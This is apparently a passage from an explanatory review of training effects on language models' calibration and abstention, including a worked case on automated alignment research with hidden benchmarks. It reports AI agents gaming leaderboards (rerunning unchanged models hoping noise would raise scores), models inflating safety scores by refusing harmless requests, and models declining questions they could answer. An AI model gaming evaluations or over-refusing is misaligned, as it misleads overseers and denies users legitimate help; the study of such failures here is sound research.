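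That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the gap widens when a model gets better at answering, even if its abstention stays the same. The reasoning version also wasn't always trained from the ordinary version. Still, the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning.

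*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. Raising the reasoning effort made the models abstain less. This setting changes how long an already trained model reasons, so the result is consistent with the s1.1 result but doesn't isolate an effect of training.

Some of the latest models have the opposite problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's Astra 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one should have made abstention much more common, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average and 11 for Astra. Astra abstains on most questions whether or not a correct answer is available, so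 simply counting abstentions would misleadingly make it look by far the most aware of its limits.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, has a similar result. GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of attempts at recognition questions, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time. Both tests show that a strong reasoning model may decline some questions, but neither includes the same model before and after training, so we can't tell from them what caused the caution.

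### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Under a reward like the arithmetic company's, even a guess that is probably wrong earns more on average than "I don't know". Ravikumar points out that popular benchmarks score models in the same way. MMLU questions have four choices, so a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns 0.

The group-based method GRPO, which the physics experiment used, turns this difference into changes to the model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem: one lucky right answer, four wrong answers and three replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess gets a weight of about 2.6, and the other seven attempts each get about −0.4. Training therefore discourages each honest reply just as much as each wrong answer.

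A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is better than declining only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. Ravikumar cites a test by Jackson and colleagues (2025) with a one-point penalty, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

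This explains why training could push a model towards guessing, but not how far the habit spreads to other subjects. If the arithmetic company's training problems all have answers and the model never declines one, the reward has no honest refusals to discourage. Any loss of caution on other questions would then come from generalisation, which the company can discover only by testing.

### A reward for honest confidence

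Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for right answers and subtract a penalty for misleading confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

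Could a model raise its reward by giving hopeless answers and admitting that they are hopeless? Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the best confidence is $q=p$, since that removes the last term. The reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

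A logarithmic penalty also favours stating the true probability, but it lacks this property. It can be so severe that the model scores higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores about −0.3 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics. Some copies got the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and others got RLCR. They warmed up one further copy by training it to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. "Elsewhere" in the table means the average over five or six datasets not used in training.

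| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 | 50% | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 39 | 56% | 47.8% | 45 | 53% |
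| Right or wrong | 72.9% | 26 | 47% | 52.5% | 49 | 52% |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 67% | 50.9% | 25 | 60% |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 8 | 78% | 43.8% | 18 | 66% |

On HotpotQA itself, the ordinary reward reduced calibration error from 53 to 37 points because the model got more answers right. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%, as they would if the model claimed complete certainty after every answer, and its AUROC is no better than chance. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error grew from 40 to 46 points. A developer who tested calibration only on the training subject would have reported an improvement and missed this increase.

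On both training subjects, models trained with RLCR were nearly as accurate as those trained with the ordinary reward, and their confidence was much more informative. Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects, but the error there was still large, at 21 to 25 points. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the gain came from the reward.

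The model given the warm-up had the best calibration outside mathematics, but its accuracy there was 4 points below the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that imitating the 500 examples made it lose other skills. A company that adopts a calibration reward should therefore keep testing accuracy in subjects it didn't train on. These results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may respond differently.

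### Declining questions the model could answer

Training can also make a model too ready to decline to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems in which every conclusion was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice tests.

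Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described its choice of the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and found that the habit emerges through this training. They argue that models learn to imitate abstention without being unsure.

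Their evidence supports a weaker claim. When they removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so this is what one would see if the models knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest:

$$0.32+0.68\times 0.5=0.66$$

Many of the abstentions could therefore have been honest, but the models also declined a good number of problems they could solve. A test made only of unanswerable questions would not reveal this.

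Training models to abstain can have the same drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, which was fine-tuned to abstain. Its rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, up from 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions that Trust-Align newly declined. Trust-Align's overall accuracy on answerable questions was 22.7%, down from 49.1% for the original model, although it was about as accurate when it did answer.

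This loss may be avoidable. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not hurt its performance on other tasks. Song and colleagues found only a small loss, perhaps because 90% of their training problems were answerable.

### What a model learns when it trains on its own accuracy

A developer could train a model only to predict whether it will be right, without rewarding its answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: two on general science, two on arithmetic and one on medicine. Science and arithmetic each had a four-option set and a ten-option set. The training and test questions came from different topics within each set. The models had to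 predict their accuracy before answering.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from a change in method, because the researchers asked the models for a number before training but read confidence from their internal activity afterward.

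They then checked what the trained confidence was tracking. One candidate was accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option over the rest, whether or not it is correct:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same option and largest if it picks at random. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, but if the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01.

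On science and medicine, the models' trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, so they were highly confident on many questions where they consistently chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test topic closely resembled the training topics, confidence followed accuracy. But when the arithmetic-trained models were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

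On questions close to its training data, a model seems to learn its track record, much as an outside observer could. On questions further away, it relies on how settled its own answer is. This arguably counts as self-knowledge, because it is information about the model rather than a cue in the question's wording. But it can't expose mistakes the model makes consistently, which are the ones users most need warning about. The study covers small models answering without written reasoning, so reasoning models might do better by checking their work.

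### Does trained self-knowledge carry over?

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to answer trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, to answer yes or no when asked if they knew the answer.

1. Make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights.
2. Ask every copy both kinds of question.
3. Give one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches whether the answer was right.
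4. Move the model's weights towards the changes that earned the most points, and repeat.

Right answers earn a point because a model rewarded only for matching could answer wrongly on purpose and always say no. The method computes no gradient, but the scores still determine how the weights change, so this measure of self-knowledge is part of the training objective.

Park and colleagues use $d'$ to measure how well a yes separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning not at all.

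| Model | $d'$ before | $d'$ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The smallest Qwen model is the most convincing case, because its $d'$ rose sharply while its accuracy fell slightly. The agreement between its replies and its knowledge also rose, from 52.3% to 64.6%, with a prompt it had never trained on that told it to reply "I don't know" when unsure. For the 7B model, this agreement rose by 6.7 points, but accuracy with the same prompt rose by 7.4 points, so better answers could explain the gain.

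To rule out that the models were merely recognising familiar topics, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events and then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that the model was using its own knowledge. However, the agreement between its yes-or-no replies and its answers fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, while about 51% of its answers were right. These figures are consistent only if the model said yes to about one question in a thousand, so the higher $d'$ is based on very few replies, and the model's judgement of the new facts would have been nearly useless to a user.

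In other experiments, surface cues were clearly responsible. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) examined models fine-tuned to recognise unanswerable questions about a robot's surroundings. The models gave identical replies to the same question in different scenes, and simple classifiers given only the question's text did equally well. The models had learned which wordings tended to appear in unanswerable questions, which would look like self-knowledge on any test with similar wording.

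### Holding out a different measure

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained reasoning models with a reward for spotting missing information and then stopping. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the written reasoning became 44% shorter. They kept the training and test questions separate, but both came from AbstentionBench and the same collection of incomplete mathematics problems. The test can therefore show that the training worked on new questions of a familiar kind, but it isn't an independent check for side effects on self-knowledge, because the models have practised the task it tests.

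After a model is trained on one self-knowledge task, a different one may still work as a held-out test. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to rate their confidence in single answers or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Improvement on one task did not reliably carry over to the other. Training on both did help in new subjects. On medical questions, AUROC was 79%, compared with 75% after training on one task, and calibration error was 15 points instead of 18. These gains are a good reason to train on both tasks, but then neither can serve as a held-out test.

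If the arithmetic company adds RLCR to its training on two-step sums, it will be training stated confidence directly. Its 500-question confidence test will still show whether the improvement reaches longer sums, just as the hard tier does for accuracy. To look for side effects on self-knowledge, the company needs a task it hasn't rewarded, such as choosing which answers to withdraw or noticing that a sum lacks a number. A test with incomplete sums should also include complete ones, so that a model can't pass by declining everything. If the company later trains on incomplete sums, as Song and colleagues did, it will need to hold out a different task.

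## A worked case: hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's automated alignment research

Keeping any test independent is hard when an automated search tries hundreds of training methods and adjusts to every score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes such a search from Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten undesirable behaviours, which the paper calls alignment failures, out of small open models. One of these behaviours is concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently instead of signalling what the model doesn't know.

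For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated these steps:

1. Read a survey of published methods and a leaderboard of the team's earlier attempts.
2. Choose a method and write a short paper describing it, before any result exists.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
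5. Get the scores from a separate program and post them on the leaderboard.

This is hill-climbing, which means trying many versions and building on those that raise a chosen score. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

### Seven tests for one behaviour

Chen and colleagues gave every benchmark one of three roles. These are the tests they used for concealing uncertainty.

| Role | Tests | What the agents learn |
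|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a test of the calibration of stated confidence, and AbstentionBench | The result on each test, after every attempt |
| Hidden | Uncertainty on science questions from a collection called SciQ | Nothing |
| Capability | 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) | Pass or fail |

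The other nine failures had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks each, one hidden benchmark and the same three capability tests.

A hidden benchmark had to test for the same cause of failure as the hill-climbing set, but with different material. Chen and colleagues distinguish, for example, between a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because its instructions tell it to. Fixing the first kind of lying may not fix the second, so a hidden benchmark for the second would not be a fair check of a fix for the first.

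Some hidden tests differed much more than others from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The hidden test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, put the model in a new setting where it uses tools. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. The science questions fall in between, because they cover a new subject but test the same kind of self-knowledge. They can show whether a gain in expressing uncertainty carries over to another subject, but not whether the model has also become better at, say, choosing which answers to withdraw.

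The agents knew that a hidden benchmark existed but not which one it was, and file permissions kept them from reading it. The secrecy was weaker than ARC-AGI's, because most of the benchmarks are public and Opus 4.8 may have been trained on some of them. An agent could have designed a method with a well-known test in mind without opening the file.

### A score limited by the weakest test

The score for each benchmark $b$ is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training has closed:

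$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that rises from 50% to 70% has closed 40% of the gap to 100%. The total is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, the total is zero, so an agent can't get a high total by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

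The results for sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, show how much the choice of average matters. The winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on one test and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was only 26.4%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have given it about 36%.

Measuring gains as a share of the gap magnifies noise near the top of the scale. For a model that starts at 85%, one extra point closes almost 7% of the gap, compared with less than 2% for a model that starts at 40%. Chen and colleagues therefore used only hill-climbing benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90%. They also required a score above 5%, since a model near zero may lack the ability to do the task.

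On concealing uncertainty, the agents tried 188 methods on Olmo 3 7B, and the best closed 39% of the gap. About halfway through, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation because it was scoring better. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden science questions, and the gain persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the method they had selected for further testing to a model twice as large. They plot the science scores but don't give the numbers, so it's hard to say how much of the gain carried over.

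It is also unclear how much of the 39% reflects better self-knowledge. A model can lower its calibration error without getting better at spotting its mistakes, and it could raise its recall on AbstentionBench by declining to answer more often. Chen and colleagues tried to design the scoring so that refusing or hedging on everything would not help, but a milder shift towards caution could still explain part of the gain.

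### Better on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases

| Failure | Best hill-climbing score | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New reasons to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | A setting with tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new type of disguise |
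| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions, with repeated pressure |

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training had made no real difference, this would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 times. This is good evidence that the agents did more than exploit quirks of the tests they were optimising for. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, because even a small gain is enough to beat an untrained model.

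The scores in the table are less trustworthy than the hidden results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they are probably too high, since each is typically the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping noise would raise its score.

The number of attempts also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages the ideas of six researchers, including the bad ones. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the researchers' best idea, even though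 it came from a long search.

### What happened with only one benchmark

To test whether the variety of hill-climbing tests mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse on that benchmark than before training.

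Chen and colleagues then ran a larger version with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. In each team, the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within three percentage points of zero.

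Models could also easily score well on a single benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind. The jailbreak teams had a separate check that rejected models for refusing too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

These results cover only four single-benchmark teams and two failures, but they are consistent. They suggest that when a developer uses one confidence test to guide training, the score can rise a lot without any improvement on other tests of the same behaviour. The developer would discover this only by running those other tests. Optimising several tests together seems to work better, although it leaves fewer tests to hold out.

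### The hidden benchmark becomes a validation set

To choose one method per failure for more thorough testing, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods from each leaderboard and picked the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark. Because they used its scores to pick a method, they describe the benchmark as a validation set for that choice, even though the agents had never seen the scores.

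The bias is small here. If Chen and colleagues chose among three equally good methods using 200 questions, luck would raise the winner's score by about three points on average. The ten-out-of-ten result is unaffected, because it concerns the methods that were already at the top of the leaderboards. But the chosen method's score on the hidden benchmark was no longer an unbiased measurement, so they needed another test.

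The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays out invented scenarios with the model under test and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so the result has no selection bias. However, the agents, auditor and judge all came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same problems.

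The audit also gave information the leaderboard didn't. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each.

| Method | Deception (audit score) | Prompt injection (audit score) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
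| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. Above the middle, the hill-climbing score kept rising but the audit score barely changed. The better-scoring methods may have started to fit the benchmarks rather than the behaviour. The audit may also have been unable to detect small gains, since the deception scores have an uncertainty of about 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right with only four methods per failure.

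Chen and colleagues also repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, this time allowing only methods that a judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner had a better hill-climbing score than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it hardly improved on the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had about equal hill-climbing scores, but the new one was much safer in the audit. Someone who saw only the hill-climbing scores would have chosen the worse sycophancy method and had no reason to prefer the safer power-seeking method.

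### A check that missed large losses

The capability tests checked for side effects. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if, on at least one of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

With the winning methods, MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and GSM8K scores did so in seven. The largest falls on GSM8K were 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. But instruction-following, measured by IFEval, fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination).

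All of these methods passed because the check usually missed drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say so in their appendix, where they describe the check as ruling out a collapse in ability rather than showing that ability is unchanged.

Part of the problem is the rule about overlapping intervals. Suppose each interval extends $h$ points on either side of the score. The intervals separate only when the drop exceeds $2h$, whereas an ordinary test of the difference between two independent scores needs a drop of only

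$$\sqrt{h^2+h^2}\approx 1.4h$$

With the same questions, the ordinary test would have detected drops of about 8 or 9 points, so it would probably have flagged all five large drops. A longer test could have detected smaller ones. But a stricter rule would also disqualify more harmless methods by chance, which matters when a search runs the check hundreds of times.

The ten results are more worrying together than individually, because a single drop of a few points could easily be noise, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be. The cases share five starting models, so they aren't fully independent, but an unlucky draw of questions wouldn't explain losses this large and consistent. A developer who looked only at the ten passes would have missed the pattern.

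Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong given these falls. The original abstract of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), said "preserving general capability", but the revised version has the more careful "largely preserving".

The capability tests also were not fully held out. They weren't used to compute gradients, but the agents learned after each attempt whether a method had passed and could adjust the next one. The best deception method included extra training on following format instructions, which its description says were inspired by IFEval. This broke no rule, since the method didn't copy IFEval's questions, but it is a form of training on the test task. Even so, the model's IFEval score fell by about 10 points, and its loss on less familiar kinds of instruction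 could be larger.

The three tests leave other side effects unmeasured. Nine of the ten searches included no test of uncertainty. For instance, training a model to resist pressure from users might also make it more confident when it is wrong, and the sycophancy search would not have detected this. The searches also included no reasoning test harder than GSM8K, which may be hard enough for a 2-billion-parameter model, but a stronger model would need a harder test.

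### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each search optimised ten behaviours at once, including concealing uncertainty, so a method that fixed one by damaging another was unlikely to score well. On GLM, only 6 of 340 submissions made concealing uncertainty worse, while 135 made the model more willing to give harmful help. Most of these losses were small.

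A new check rejected models that refused more harmless requests than the untrained model did. It accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM. The table compares the best accepted submission with the highest-scoring rejected one.

| | Accepted | Rejected for refusing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Gap closed on concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Gap closed on deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |

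Without the check, the search would have chosen a model that looked much better at admitting uncertainty but was also less helpful. The accepted model only just passed, and in the other search the winner cleared the same limit by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. A long search tends to use up whatever loss a pass-or-fail check allows, so developers should expect the winner to score close to the limit and retest it with new questions.

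These searches used Petri as the hill-climbing score, so it was no longer an independent test, and Chen and colleagues report no hidden benchmark in its place. The same applies to their most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is strikingly close for a method with about 2,400 training examples, but the agent had optimised for the same audit that produced the 65% figure.

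### Failures with no benchmark to climb

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, which they contrast with research whose results people find hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating this harder kind of research could produce systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. A hidden benchmark offers little protection against such errors if nobody knows how to write a valid one.

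Even for the ten failures, the benchmarks and audits only approximate how models behave in real use. Chen and colleagues note that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure, that developers will need new benchmarks as models improve, and that the 28 researchers they paid for ideas may not represent the strongest in the field.

They also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap for concealing uncertainty, because reinforcement learning on mathematics sharply reduced refusals in Song and colleagues' experiments. A developer who fixes this failure first and then trains on reasoning could lose much of the benefit, and would have to rerun the uncertainty tests afterwards to find out.

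## Reading a changed score: noise, format and models that recognise tests

When a held-out test score changes after training, the cause may not be a side effect. The change may be due to chance, or the model may now write its answers in a form that the test handles better or worse. The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Developers can check for each of these, usually by running one more comparison.

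### What 200 questions can detect

Suppose the arithmetic company has a test of 200 sums, some with a number missing. The model should answer the complete sums and decline the others. It handles 100 correctly before training and 90 afterwards, a fall of 5 percentage points.

If the company used different questions each time, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5.0 points. By chance alone, the difference would fall within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The company therefore could not call its 5-point fall a side effect.

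If it used the same questions both times, it can compare the results one by one and ignore every question whose result stayed the same. When a share $d$ of the $n$ results change, the threshold is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

which is 4.4 points if 10% of 200 results change. Say that 15 results went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If every change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The same 5-point fall is now fairly good evidence of damage.

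| Questions | Threshold with different questions (points) | Threshold with the same questions, 10% of results changing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

These thresholds limit false alarms, but a developer can still miss a real change. A true fall of 4.4 points would cross the 4.4-point threshold only about half the time. With 200 questions, the true change has to be about 6 points for an 80% chance of detection if the questions stay the same, and about 14 points if they differ. The capability check in Anthropic's automated research missed large drops for much the same reason.

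Batteries with many sub-scores also produce false alarms. If a developer checks 32 independent sub-scores at the 95% level, there is an 81% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when nothing has. The developer can require stronger evidence for each sub-score, or retest the suspicious ones on new questions.

### How often an unchanged model seems to improve

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured false changes directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, in several ways and ran an untrained copy through the same tests. Anything the untrained copy appeared to learn or forget between two runs had to be a measurement error.

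In one check, the copy answered 200 competition problems twice, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so the answers should have been identical. In the second run, the copy appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. Most such changes came from batching, in which a server processes many requests together, which slightly shifts the numerical results. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

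A reader using the paired calculation would correctly attribute a split of 9 to 6 to chance. The error is to treat each changed problem as an ability gained or lost. When Xu and colleagues ran the model 128 times on each problem and counted a problem as solved only if about half the attempts succeeded, they found one loss and no gains.

Even 128 failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem. Researchers sometimes say that training has expanded a model's abilities if it solves, at least once, a problem that it never solved before. By this rule, the untrained copy expanded its abilities on 7 of 25 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, although it solved each of the seven only once. Such lucky successes are unsurprising, because a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem fails all 128 attempts 53% of the time, and then has a 47% chance of solving it at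 least once in the next 128.

Requiring two successes seemed to fix the problem, because it removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison across 110 pairs of untrained runs, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. They propose a different test:

1. Run the untrained model several times and pool the results. On AIME, eleven runs gave 1,408 attempts per problem.
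2. Make 128 attempts at each problem with the trained model.
3. Use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely it is that so many of the successes would fall among the trained model's attempts if training had changed nothing.
4. Correct for the number of problems, so that on average no more than about 5% of the reported gains are false.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it once in 128. If training had no effect, a single success would fall among the trained model's attempts $128/1536$, or 8.3%, of the time. Two successes would both fall there 0.7% of the time, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

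Xu and colleagues checked the test by treating each of the eleven untrained runs in turn as the "trained" model. The test showed no gains in any of them, but with only eleven runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24% per run. They then compared two kinds of training on 60 AIME problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved performance on 33 to 37 problems in each of three runs. Training on the model's own most common answers improved performance on 19 problems in one run and 4 in each of the other two.

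The test detects gains, so a developer looking for damage would reverse its direction. Xu and colleagues counted losses separately, on 1,163 problems that the starting model solved about half the time. After training on its own correct solutions, the model's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved before. An untrained model typically "lost" 8. An average score alone would not have shown these losses, though the count is high partly because the chosen problems were borderline.

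More attempts can't remove the variation between training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the same self-training method with different random seeds, which control the random choices made in training, accuracy on one set of problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged training code, which estimates that a check with one seed would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses this variation to measure a benchmark's noise. A developer should therefore repeat the training with at least three seeds before claiming that a training method has a side effect, though one run is enough to decide whether a particular model has become worse.

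### Longer answers and different wording

Training can change how a model presents its answers as well as how good they are. In the *Phantom Gains* experiments, the model that learned from a stronger one also copied its wordy style. The share of replies that ran past the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and unfinished answers counted as failures, so the most effective training method appeared to do the most damage. Developers can catch this by recording reply length at every checkpoint and repeating the test with a higher limit.

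The wording of the questions also affects scores. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks with valid rephrasings of the same problems, and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy averaged 74.7 points. An ordinary rewording presumably has a much smaller effect, but a particular wording may still suit the trained model better than it suited the starting model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that putting questions into the official chat format substantially lowered the scores of two untrained Qwen models. Training that only taught those models to cope with the chat format would look like a gain in mathematics.

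For a fair comparison, the developer tests both models with several prompt wordings and also tests the starting model with the wording that works best for it. The developer chooses that wording using separate questions.

### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the more surprising finding that scores can rise even when the training reward is weak or useless. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the group-based method from the physics experiment, using such rewards in place of one for correct answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

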